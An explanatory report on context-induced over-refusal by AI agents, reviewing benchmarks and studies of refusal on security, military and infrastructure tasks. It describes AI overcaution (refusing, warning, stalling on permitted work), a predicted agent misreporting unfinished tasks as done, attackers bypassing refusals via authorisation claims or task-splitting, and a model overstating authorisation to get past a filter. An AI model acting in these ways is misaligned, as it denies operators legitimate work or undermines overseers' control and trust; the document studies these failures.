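# How sensitive context makes AI agents refuse, over-warn or stall on valid tasks

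## What it means for context to deny service

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads an instruction, chooses an action such as a shell command or a call to another program, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or gives up. Firms use agents for routine technical work such as renewing certificates, patching servers, and reading logs. The person or firm that sets an agent to work is its operator.

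Agents sometimes fail at tasks they have the skill to do because something near the request looks dangerous, such as a log full of attack terms, a client in the defence sector, the name of a disputed region, or a refusal earlier in the conversation. The task is harmless and the operator has every right to order it, but the agent refuses, adds excessive warnings, or waits for permission that nobody is there to give. To the operator this looks like an outage, though nobody attacked anything. Researchers have rarely tested for this directly in agents that do infrastructure work. Much of the evidence comes from chat, where a model answers messages but takes no actions, so the results may not apply to agents.

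### How context reaches an agent

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that act through tools, describes the agent's loop as a growing history. Before each step, the model has the user's instruction, a first view of the environment and, for every earlier step, a short written thought, the action taken and the resulting observation. The model uses this history to produce its next thought and action, which is a tool call, a final answer or a stop. A tool call changes the state of the environment and returns a new observation, which joins the history. A worrying line the agent reads at step 3 can therefore still affect its choice at step 30, unless the surrounding software trims the history.

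Context is everything the model reads besides the request. Some of it is in place before the work begins: the system prompt (standing text that sets out the agent's role and rules), the names and descriptions of the tools, and any earlier turns of the conversation. The rest arrives during the work, in files, logs and tool results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists similar material for investigators to examine after an agent misbehaves. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) gives everyday examples, such as a username, the contents of files, a job description and the place where a user keeps back-ups. That paper also counts the request as context, but this report leaves it out so that an experimenter can hold the request fixed and vary everything around it.

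### A running example

In this invented case, a hosting company runs an agent that maintains its clients' servers. One client, a furniture retailer, has TLS certificates that expire tonight. These are the files a web server uses to prove its identity to browsers. The agent has to obtain new certificates, install them on four load balancers (machines that spread incoming traffic over several servers), restart each balancer so that it loads the new certificate, and check that it has. The retailer has agreed to a 90-minute change window, during which it accepts brief disruption. If the window closes with the work half done, customers who visit the site in the morning will see a browser warning.

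Little in the retailer's context is likely to alarm a model. But the same commands can come with more alarming context, such as a defence ministry in place of the retailer, hostnames that include the name of a disputed region, or a report of last month's break-in left attached to the ticket.

### Valid tasks, over-refusal and denial of service

A valid task is one that the operator is entitled to have done and that a competent human engineer would do without objection. The certificate job is valid for the retailer, and equally valid for the ministry if the hosting company holds the contract. Validity depends on the facts, and the agent may see only some of them. The model can read an authorisation claim, which is a statement in the text that the user has permission, but it cannot check whether the claim is true.

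Over-refusal means declining a valid task on safety grounds, and researchers first measured it in chat. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, it contrasts killing a Python process with killing a person. Newer models came to answer nearly all of these questions properly, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) scaled the idea up to 80,000 machine-written prompts and 32 models.

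Over-refusal needs a broader definition for agents, because an agent can abandon a task without refusing it. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-refusal when the agent leaves an authorised task undone even though, at some step, it had a safe action available that could still have led to completion. The agent must also have refused, stopped, given a reply that nobody could act on, or avoided the action it needed to take. An ordinary mistake does not count unless the record of the run shows that the agent misjudged what was safe or permitted.

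Context-induced denial of service is the failure to complete a valid task because the context, not the task, made the system too cautious. The "system" includes more than the model, because a provider filter (a classifier that the model's provider runs) can block a request that the model itself would have accepted. The term is borrowed from security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *denial of service (DoS)* as preventing authorised access to resources or delaying time-critical operations, where time-critical can mean milliseconds or hours. NIST's definition doesn't require an attacker, so a certificate renewal that misses its 90-minute window meets it.

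Most writing on denial of service against language models assumes an attacker, and often a drain on computing resources. OWASP's list of security risks for applications built on language models includes *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which concerns users who can run excessive and uncontrolled queries. *OTora* (2026) describes attacks in which text planted in web pages or emails makes an agent reason at great length while its answers stay correct. An over-cautious agent may instead use very little computing time and leave the job undone.

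Attackers can also exploit a model's caution. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) studies attacks that trigger false alarms in a model's safeguards to deny service to legitimate users. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) found that phrases of one to five tokens (roughly, short words) in a robot's audio channel could halt it when worded as ordinary safety alerts. Two different phrases worked two to four times as well as one phrase repeated. If agents in a server room add up separate cues in the same way, several mildly alarming details could stop a job that none of them would stop alone, though the robot experiments do not test that. The mechanism is the same without an attacker, but in the certificate example there is no intruder to shut out, and the alarming details may be true and useful facts about the client.

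Recent work has already used the term where there is no attacker. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used "safety-induced denial-of-service" to describe chat models that refused to help legitimate cyber defenders. In a companion post, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) listed the harms as slower incident response, worse analysis under pressure and less effective collaboration between people and AI.

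### Four outward forms

Refusal is the easiest form to notice. The agent says it will not touch the ministry's certificates and ends the run, so the operator can call a human engineer with most of the window left.

Degraded or warning-laden help takes longer to spot. The agent writes a renewal script but leaves out the restarts, or it returns four paragraphs on the risks of changing production systems and recommends talking to the security team. Chat researchers classify such replies in different ways. Röttger and colleagues label a reply that mixes declining with answering as a partial refusal. Campbell and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, soft refusals that deflect with an explanation, and degraded assistance that stays generic and avoids usable detail. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of whether refusal carries over from text to tool use, has only two labels and counts a hedged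 or conditional reply as compliance if it still delivers the content or the tool call. That rule is sensible for harmful requests, where delivery is what matters. For the certificate job, a run that issued its commands forty minutes late and with many caveats would pass under the same rule.

An agent can also give poor help for innocent reasons. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes an agent that falls back on generic advice because rate limits sometimes prevent it from accessing the order history it needs. An operator who sees only the reply could easily mistake the generic advice for caution.

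The third form is repeated confirmation. The agent asks before ordering the certificates, before each of the four installations and before each of the four restarts. Each question is defensible, but if a person takes ten minutes to answer each of the nine, the window will close before the work is done.

In a stall, the agent neither refuses the task nor finishes it. For example, it might ask for approval at two in the morning, when nobody is on shift to answer, and the run ends there. Campbell and colleagues warn of something worse, an agent that fails silently and reports the task as complete. Their data are single chat replies, so this is a prediction about agents rather than an observation.

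### Matched pairs and the completion gap

Agents also fail for dull reasons: a mistyped path, a certificate authority that times out. To find out what the context did, an experimenter needs a matched pair, two versions of one task that differ only in the context under test. The completion gap is the completion rate in the neutral version minus the rate in the sensitive version. Suppose the hosting company ran its job 100 times for the retailer and 100 times for a sensitive client, with these invented results:

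| Outcome of the run | Furniture retailer | Sensitive client |
|---|---|---|
| Completed within the window | 92 | 71 |
| Refused | 1 | 8 |
| Partial or advice-only help | 1 | 5 |
| Still working through confirmations at the end | 1 | 6 |
| Stalled | 1 | 6 |
| Ordinary technical error | 4 | 4 |

The completion gap is 92 − 71 = 21 points, but refusals rose by only 7. A count of refusals would therefore miss two thirds of the gap, including every stall, because a stalled run contains no refusal for a classifier to find. The neutral column matters just as much, because 29 runs failed for the sensitive client but 8 also failed for the retailer, and caution about the client cannot explain those 8.

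If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error on this gap is about 10 points either way. With a quarter as many runs, the margin would be roughly as wide as the gap. The gap is also a difference between two outcome rates, not the probability that any single run would have flipped, and *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business settings, gives the same caution about its own comparisons.

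Completion is also easier to score for some tasks than for others. In a study by Yang and colleagues, people rated the same agent runs twice. Their helpfulness scores, on a four-point scale, matched exactly only 49.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for their scores of how risky the tool calls were. A certificate job avoids much of this disagreement because a script can check whether each load balancer serves the new file.

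Published work comes close to this design but does not quite match it. XSTest provides an early hint from chat models. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it. The questions were identical, so the system prompt made the difference. However, XSTest measured only refusal, and the model had no task to carry out.

Yang and colleagues tested agents on families of tasks built on a shared workflow, including a plainly worded harmless version and one with alarming words but the same permissions. GPT-5.5 completed 28.7% of the alarming but authorised tasks. The results pool completion of the plain version with the other versions, so the completion gap between the two can't be calculated. The alarming words are also in the instruction, so the test measures the effect of vocabulary more than of surrounding context. The completion rate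 excludes runs that left no record, so a hang severe enough to prevent one would not count as a failure.

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, showed agents the same practice servers under a local address and under a real website's address. Six of the eight models handled the security tests capably at the local address, but three of those six refused every time at the public address. The address clearly mattered, though Jones and colleagues scored skill at the local address and refusal at the public one. A human tester might also pause at a public address, at least until they had checked where it led.

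Context should sometimes change what an agent does. For example, it would be dangerous for an agent to ignore a note that the client has cancelled the change window. A matched pair therefore isolates needless caution only if the detail that differs does not affect what the agent is permitted to do. *DEPUTYBENCH* uses one comparison that changes only the fact deciding authorisation and another that makes irrelevant rewrites. Averaged across six models, success was equivalent with and without the irrelevant rewrites, but only Gemini 4 met the equivalence test individually. Because there were only 28 tasks, the other models' failure to meet it is weak evidence that irrelevant details affected them.

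### When caution pays

Some blocking of valid tasks is the price of stopping harmful ones, and a short calculation gives the price. Let *p* be the probability that a task is harmful, *H* the cost of carrying out a harmful task, and *B* the cost of blocking a valid one. Acting has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Acting is the better choice when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

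*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

With *B* = 1 and *H* = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If 100 jobs each carry a 3% chance of harm, doing them all has an expected loss of 3 × 50 = 150, while blocking them all has an expected loss of 97. Blocking is the better choice, even though 97 operators with valid tasks get nothing. Refusing a valid task therefore doesn't by itself prove bad judgement. The rule is a standard for judging such decisions and doesn't describe what happens inside a model.

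If a human's answer would settle the doubt and asking loses *k*, asking is better than acting when *pH* exceeds *k*. With *k* = 0.1 and *H* = 50, that happens at a probability of 0.2%, a tenth of the threshold for blocking, so an agent that follows the rule will ask far more readily than it refuses. If nobody answers, the loss from asking rises from *k* to all of *B*.

Yang and colleagues instead define the goal as completing as many authorised tasks as possible while keeping the rate of forbidden side effects below a fixed limit. Under this definition, once the agent is below the limit, needless blocking reduces the number of tasks completed and has no benefit.

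Context can push a decision over the threshold in two ways. It can raise the estimate of *p*, as when a hostname lifts the apparent chance of harm from 0.1% to 3% while the true chance stays the same. It can also raise the estimate of *H*. If a mistake would do 500 units of harm at the ministry but 50 at the retailer, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the agent should turn down jobs it would have accepted for the retailer. But an expired certificate probably does more damage at the ministry as well. If *B* is therefore 10 instead of 1, the threshold returns to 2%. An agent that accounts for the greater harm from a mistake at an important client, but not the greater harm from doing nothing, will block too much there, even when its estimate of *p* is right.

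## Attack-like vocabulary and claims of permission

A certificate job can contain attack vocabulary even when nobody intends harm. If last month's break-in report is still attached to the ticket, the agent will read words such as "exploit" and "payload" before it touches a server. A hosting company that fears a refusal may then add a line saying the agent has permission to do the work. "Defensive Refusal Bias" provides the most detailed evidence on both kinds of text. Campbell and colleagues found more refusals when a request contained attack vocabulary, and more still when it also claimed permission. They tested single chat replies, not agents.

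### The competition study

The 2,390 requests come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which student teams defend live computer systems while professional attackers try to break in. The students wrote under pressure about real faults. Because the competition permitted the work, Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as a mistake. That is slightly too strong, since at least one student wanted an offensive tool for practice, and a human expert might have questioned that request too.

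Campbell and colleagues presented the study in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but all three models they tested date from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. Overall, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

Refusal rates varied widely by task. They were 43.8% for system hardening (closing off unneeded access and tightening settings), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis. The paper does not give the number of requests in each category, so 43.8% could be 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160. The sorting was also crude. For example, a request to install antivirus software would count as malware analysis because it contains the word "virus".

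The results for wording are easier to check. Campbell and colleagues published the percentages below and the overall total. The other counts are the only whole numbers that are consistent with those figures.

| Requests | Refused | Count |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.2% | 291 of 2,390 |
| No attack term | 11.2% | 255 of 2,272 |
| Attack term | 30.5% | 36 of 118 |
| Attack term, no claim of permission | 28.7% | 31 of 108 |
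| Attack term and claim of permission | 50.0% | 5 of 10 |

Requests with attack terms were refused 2.72 times as often as requests without them (30.5% versus 11.2%). The refusal rate was 50.0% when requests with attack terms also claimed permission, but that figure is based on only ten requests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, which includes the 28.7% rate for requests with attack terms and no such claim.

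### How reliable the refusal labels are

A program labelled each reply a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list. The list included plain refusals, such as a statement that the model cannot help, but also references to policy and warnings that something could be misused. A reply that answered the question in full and added a line about misuse could therefore be counted as a refusal.

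Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The program had labelled 50% of them as refusals and the humans 35%, and the two disagreed on a fifth of the sample. So the program wrongly labelled 35 replies as refusals and missed 5 actual refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion depends on how they chose the 200 replies. The program labeled half of the sample as refusals but only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample isn't representative. If they drew 100 replies from each label, the same error rates across all 2,390 replies would give about 102 false alarms and 105 missed refusals, and the true total would still be close to 12%.

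The errors matter more for the comparison between groups. Helpful replies about exploits probably include misuse warnings more often than helpful replies about mail servers. If so, most of the false alarms occur on requests with attack terms, and the ratio of 2.72 is too high.

### The groups are not matched pairs

Campbell and colleagues used a list of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", to sort existing requests into those with attack terms and those without. They describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but their procedure does not ensure this. A student who writes about a payload usually wants different work done from one who writes about a password policy. The 19-point difference therefore combines the effect of the words with the effect of the task, so it is not a completion gap as defined in the previous section.

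The same problem affects claims of permission. Across all requests, the models refused 21.8% of those with such a claim and 11.6% of those without. The percentages imply that the first group held between 110 and 140 requests. Campbell and colleagues again used a word list to find these claims, and some entries are weak signs of one. The list includes "our network" and "defender", which is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus product.

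Students may also be more likely to mention their permission when they can tell their request sounds bad. Claims of permission would then appear more often in harder or more alarming tasks, and would be associated with refusals even if they didn't cause them. In an experiment that addresses this, the researchers had a language model remove the signs of permission from the requests while keeping the technical content and any attack terms. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

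This is the closest the study comes to a matched pair. The difference fell from 10.2 points to 2.1 when the claim was removed, and harder tasks could explain the remainder. This suggests that the claim caused most of the difference. But the 8.1-point drop is only about ten replies in a group of this size, and the experiment had no control in which a model reworded the requests and left the claim in, so rewording alone might have changed some answers.

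The study has no equivalent test for vocabulary. An appendix presents the rewriting as a way to show that attack terms cause refusals, but the rewriting model had instructions to leave those terms in place.

### Similarity to harmful text

Campbell and colleagues argue that the models refuse requests for resembling harmful text, without reasoning about what the user intends. To support this, they converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and trained a simple program to predict refusals from the embeddings alone.

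AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions from embeddings had an AUC of 0.827. Predictions from the presence of attack terms and permission claims together scored 0.572, less than the 0.623 from knowing only which kind of model had replied. Refused requests also tended to be close together. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, compared with 12.3% of those of an answered one.

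Attack terms scored low, but they may still have had a sizable effect where they appeared. Only 118 requests contained any of them, and 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none, so a feature this rare could not predict most refusals. A list of forbidden words therefore explains very little of what these models did. The result for system hardening supports this, since typical hardening requests are about baselines and locked-down settings, and the study's attack list has no such words.

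The embeddings are weaker evidence for the other half of the argument. An embedding captures the topic of a request, the kind of output the user wants and often the stated purpose. A model that reasoned carefully about intent would therefore also refuse similar requests, and its refusals would be just as predictable. Campbell and colleagues did not measure how close the refused requests were to known harmful ones, and they leave open what the boundary between refused and answered requests represents.

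A better test would use wording close to that of a harmful request but make the harmless purpose obvious. The XSTest questions about killing a Python process do this for chat, and newer models answer nearly all of them. That suggests models can interpret a single alarming word correctly when the rest of the sentence makes its meaning clear. A break-in report attached to a ticket is harder, because the whole document is about an attack and only its role in the task makes it harmless.

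### What a claim of permission is worth

Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of permission might backfire because it may signal that the request is sensitive, or because it may resemble the false claims attackers use to get past safeguards. They regard either as a failure to take authorisation seriously. The threshold rule from the previous section allows a less critical interpretation, because under some conditions a careful decision-maker would also become more suspicious after such a claim.

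With a loss of 1 for blocking a valid task and 50 for carrying out a harmful one, blocking is the better choice once the probability of harm passes about 2%. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that attackers claim permission three times as often as honest users. These figures are invented. Before the claim, the odds of harm are 1 to 99. The claim multiplies them by three, which gives 3 to 99, and the probability becomes

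3 / (3 + 99) ≈ 2.9%.

The claim raises the probability of harm above the threshold for refusal. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 would be harmful and 9,900 valid. If 30% of the attackers and 10% of the honest users claim permission, 30 harmful and 990 valid requests include the claim, so about 3% of the requests with the claim are harmful. Under the rule, it is better to refuse all of them, even though 97% of the people refused are telling the truth. Among requests without the claim, the probability of harm falls to about 0.8%.

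The result depends on how often attackers make the claim relative to honest users. At these values, the claim changes the decision only if attackers make it about twice as often. If both groups make it equally often, the probability stays at 1% and the agent should ignore the claim.

A claim of permission is reassuring only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. That is hard to sustain, because once users learn that a sentence gets them help, attackers will type it every time, while some honest users won't think to. Evidence that attackers can't easily produce is much stronger. If attackers hold a credential a hundredth as often as honest users do, presenting it cuts the probability of harm from 1% to about 0.01%. This is the appeal of programmes that verify users before giving them wider access.

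Campbell and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse for agents, because operators routinely describe an agent's authority in its system prompt. Their data cannot test this prediction. A system prompt is harder for an outsider to alter than a chat message, so it is good protection against text planted in a log, but it offers no protection against an attacker who runs the agent and therefore writes the system prompt.

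One response is to give stated intent much less weight. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging a request by its technical substance. They score how much the request contributes to an attack, how risky that attack would be, how technically complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. In the threshold rule, defensive benefit roughly corresponds to the cost of blocking, attack risk to the cost of acting, and frequency among legitimate users to the probability of harm. The certificate job is technically an ordinary renewal whether or not the ticket mentions a break-in.

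Technical content can also mislead, because an attacker can split a harmful project into parts that look ordinary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes outside testers who did this in ten sessions, using requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the overall aim to the model. Four sessions led to a working exploit, and in each of them a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

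### Attackers whose claims worked

Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published contrasting findings on 4 August 2026. Its researchers studied records that criminals had accidentally left exposed online, including prompt histories from the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), when a model refused, the attackers could often get it to comply just by claiming authorisation. In the Talos post, quoted in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, the team reported no sophisticated tricks. Most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission "and the model complied".

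These were real attackers using tools that write code and can act on a computer, so this evidence is closer to the agent case than the student competition is. But neither account gives a success rate, and the records come only from criminals who carelessly exposed them. Neither account compares these attackers with others who repeated the request without claiming permission. Models do not always give the same answer twice, and some of these attackers got past a restriction just by opening a new session, so trying again may explain part of their success.

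The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Campbell and colleagues mostly compared different requests from different students, while Talos followed attackers who persisted after a refusal. The models are also up to two years apart. It is quite possible that a claim of permission makes a first refusal more likely but also helps to reverse one. In both cases, the model's response depends partly on a claim it cannot check, which harms honest users when it leads to a refusal and attackers' victims when it reverses one.

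The missing ratio for the threshold rule can't be calculated from the Talos records either, because they contain no honest users. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because some people do vulnerability research or simulated attacks for a living. He told IT Brew that a defender in the middle of an incident can't have a model declining to help.

### Security requests in 2026

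Anthropic's models now refuse legitimate security work much less often than they used to. Anthropic tests them as agents in Claude Code, its coding tool, on 61 malicious requests and 61 that they should help with, such as scanning a network, testing a website for weaknesses and analysing the output of a security test. It runs each request ten times. The table combines results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

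| Model | Helped with permitted requests, July | Same, September | Refused malicious requests, July | Same, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.8% | – | 89.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.6% | 96.9% | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 89.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 98.4% | – | 90.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in 2024, refused 19.5% of the students' requests. In the September 2026 results, each of the four models failed to help with at most about 3% of the permitted requests. The comparison is loose because the requests, scoring and setting all differ, but the new figures make a large vocabulary effect unlikely on these tasks. If half of the 61 permitted requests used alarming language and those caused every failure, Mythos 5.1 would still have failed on only about 3% of that half.

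Small differences in the table mean little. One request that fails in all ten runs lowers a model's score by 1.6 points, which equals Mythos 5.1's entire shortfall. Sonnet 5's score rose by more than five points between July and September, and Anthropic attributes such shifts to changes in the test. Not every release has improved on the last. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more in the same kind of test.

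Chat refusals are rarer still. Anthropic reported that Opus 5, with no system prompt, refused 0.09% of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, across sixteen policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 0.47% on Anthropic's consumer site, which adds a system prompt. That prompt may account for the increase, although the two versions also differed in how often the model reasoned at length before answering. The questions were not specifically about security.

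All the Claude Code figures were measured without the provider filter, but customers use Fable 5.1 with it. Anthropic expects the filter to keep blocking some harmless security work because it chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model. In a sample of defensive coding sessions, the filter blocked significantly less than Fable 5's filter, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Such defensive work includes patching, incident response and managing secure configurations, which is close to what the hosting company's agent does.

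The independent agent tests in the previous section, AgentBoundary and the work by Jones and colleagues on practice servers, are less encouraging than Anthropic's results. AgentBoundary counts finished tasks, so technical failures lower its figure, whereas Anthropic counts whether the model helped. The independent tests also used different models and tasks. Anthropic's results therefore show that some current agents rarely refuse security work because of how it looks, but not that those agents finish it.

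Since the 2024 models, the concern about claims of permission has partly shifted from agents doubting them to agents trusting them too readily. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. During internal use, Anthropic also caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Neither Anthropic nor Talos reports running the same task with and without a claim of permission, so the size and even the direction of its effect on current agents are uncertain.

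## Military, government and critical-infrastructure clients

The hosting company's agent might be more cautious about renewing certificates if the client were a defence ministry instead of the furniture retailer and nothing else changed, but this is still largely a guess. The main studies of refusal in military and infrastructure settings measure how models respond to military subjects and to requests for attacks on infrastructure. They did not repeat each task for an ordinary civilian client, so we can't calculate a completion gap from them.

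### Military questions in open chat

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report the highest refusal rates, in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that general models refuse too much. They tested 31 general-purpose models and three military ones by asking single questions in chat, and the models took no actions.

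US Army veterans, one of whom had spent 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the main set of 221 questions. They wanted questions that soldiers would really ask, and ask often, but they also chose ones that current models were likely to refuse. The results are therefore weak evidence of how models handle military questions in general. If one in twenty of an army unit's questions resembled the veterans' set, a model that refused 95% of those and answered all the others would refuse just under 5% overall.

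A program first searched each reply for fragments such as "i can't", "violat" and "safe", and counted replies with none of these as answers. A second model then sorted the rest. A reply was a refusal if the tested model declined for reasons of safety or policy. It was a deflection if the tested model gave only a generic answer or changed the subject without flatly declining. Replies in which the tested model said it didn't know went into a separate category, as did blank replies, which probably came from a provider filter.

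The program was necessary because the second model, working alone, marked many full answers as refusals. This typically happened because the military content set off the model's own safety training. FitzGerald and colleagues tried three different models in this role, and each pair agreed on at least 98.6% of replies. The researchers have not yet measured the models' accuracy against human labels, so all three could share the same mistakes.

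These are the results for eight of the general-purpose models on the veterans' questions, in per cent:

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 2.1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 69.7 | 0.0 |
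| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

MiniMax M2 refused about 25 percentage points less often than GPT-5.2 but answered only 4.5 points more often, because it deflected a fifth of the questions. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast refused 83.3% of the questions, about twice the 41.6% that the non-reasoning version refused. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and later models may behave differently.

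FitzGerald and colleagues also used language models to build two larger question sets. For one, three models wrote variations on the veterans' questions. Every model tested refused a smaller share of the variations than of the originals. GPT-5.2's refusal rate fell from 95.2% to 80.5%, and DeepSeek R1's from 25.8% to 8.9%. Models' scores on the originals and the variations were strongly correlated, so the differences between models are more reliable than any single percentage.

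The other set is a poor measure of over-refusal. It contains 1,047 questions in 62 categories, from drone swarms to personnel management. The paper describes them as legitimate, but they came from a prompt for requests that an AI assistant should refuse, such as requests for classified details, so a model that refused them may have been right. Some were also impossible to answer, including one about the weaknesses of an unspecified aircraft carrier.

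EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answered only 3.0% of the veterans' questions, but 29.6% after FitzGerald and colleagues altered it to refuse less. Its average score on ten other military tests, covering subjects such as aircraft maintenance, logistics and personnel rules, rose by only 0.3%. If the original model had been refusing many of those questions, its score should have risen much more, unless the alteration also made it less accurate. Its refusals were therefore probably concentrated on the kind of question the veterans had picked, rather than on more routine military work.

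### Multiple-choice questions on military law

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no refusals from 21 models given 519 multiple-choice questions, again in chat. The questions cover the law of war, the rules of engagement (which govern when troops may use force) and the US Defense Department's ethics regulation.

Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most questions, at nine (1.7%). Five other models refused between two and seven each, and the rest refused none. There were 33 refusals in total, about 0.3% of all replies. The true number may be lower, because Johns and colleagues counted any reply that did not match option A, B or C as a refusal, which could include formatting mistakes.

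DeepSeek R1 took both tests and refused 25.8% of the veterans' questions and 1.3% of the multiple-choice ones. The format probably explains part of the difference. A multiple-choice question already contains the possible answers, so a refusal withholds little information. One question, for example, is about the limits on an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct option is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. To pick it, a model only has to recognise a published legal rule. An open question requires the model to write the answer itself, and it might classify that answer as dangerous.

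The researchers also selected their questions in opposite ways. The veterans looked for questions that models would refuse, while Johns and colleagues checked theirs by hand to avoid violence, so that oversensitive filters would not react to keywords. Because the studies differ in both format and selection, readers can't tell from the results how much each contributed. Rewriting the veterans' questions as multiple choice would help to separate the two effects.

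Johns and colleagues suggest that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" caused some of the remaining refusals, but they did not reword the questions to check. Their account of the refusals also has an error. They write that DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories, but their results table shows only seven refused questions, each in a single category.

Both studies concern requests about military subjects, such as a soldier's question about explosives. Neither shows how often a model would refuse an ordinary technical request from a military client, such as a defence ministry that needs new certificates.

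### Security tests on infrastructure websites

Jones and colleagues did test agents with tools. As the first section described, they showed agents the same practice servers at a local address and at a real website's address. All the real addresses belonged to organisations in government, healthcare, electricity or transport, including grid operators, a city water department and an airport. The test included no retailer or other ordinary business for comparison, so agents may have refused because the address was public, regardless of the sector.

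At the real addresses, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused all of them. To justify refusing, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 cited the US law against computer fraud and noted that the address belonged to a real production website. The agents were actually facing bare, unbranded practice pages that the researchers had set up.

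In a second test, the researchers added lifelike vulnerable pages to the agent's view of the organisations' actual websites. This made the setting more realistic, but they also worded the request differently. Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate fell from 100% to zero, and six of the eight models refused 5% of the tasks or fewer. GPT-5.2 refused the most, at 62%. Jones and colleagues wanted agents to inspect the site and then refuse based on what they found, but this happened in only 18 of 800 runs.

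A third test used unmodified live websites, and the agents only had to study a feature and plan a security test. The researchers later showed each model the start of its own run and asked whether the site looked real. The models said yes in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, yet almost all the agents had continued with the task. The models may not have considered whether the site was real until they were asked, so this is weaker evidence that the agents knowingly worked on live sites. Planning a test is also less harmful than carrying one out, which is probably part of why the agents were willing to do it.

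Overall, refusals depended almost entirely on the request rather than the environment. The hosting company's agent may therefore react to a ministry's hostname in its instructions before it has looked at the server. But the agents in these tests had instructions to find and exploit weaknesses, so the results don't show that an agent would hesitate to renew a certificate for the same hostname.

### Should agents always refuse to test critical systems?

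Jones and colleagues propose dividing the targets of offensive security work into three groups. Agents would always agree to work on obvious practice targets, such as training exercises, and always refuse to work on government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. For everything else, they would inspect the target first and then decide based on context.

An agent cannot check a claim of authorisation, and users can forge documents to support one. The agent might accept some risk of being deceived in most sectors, but in the four always-refuse sectors an unauthorised test could cause immediate physical harm or disrupt a large part of society. Jones and colleagues therefore conclude that agents should not take the risk in those four.

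Under the threshold rule from the first section, if carrying out a harmful task is 5,000 times as bad as blocking a valid one, the agent should refuse once the probability of harm passes 0.02%. A typed claim of authorisation will rarely bring that probability below the threshold.

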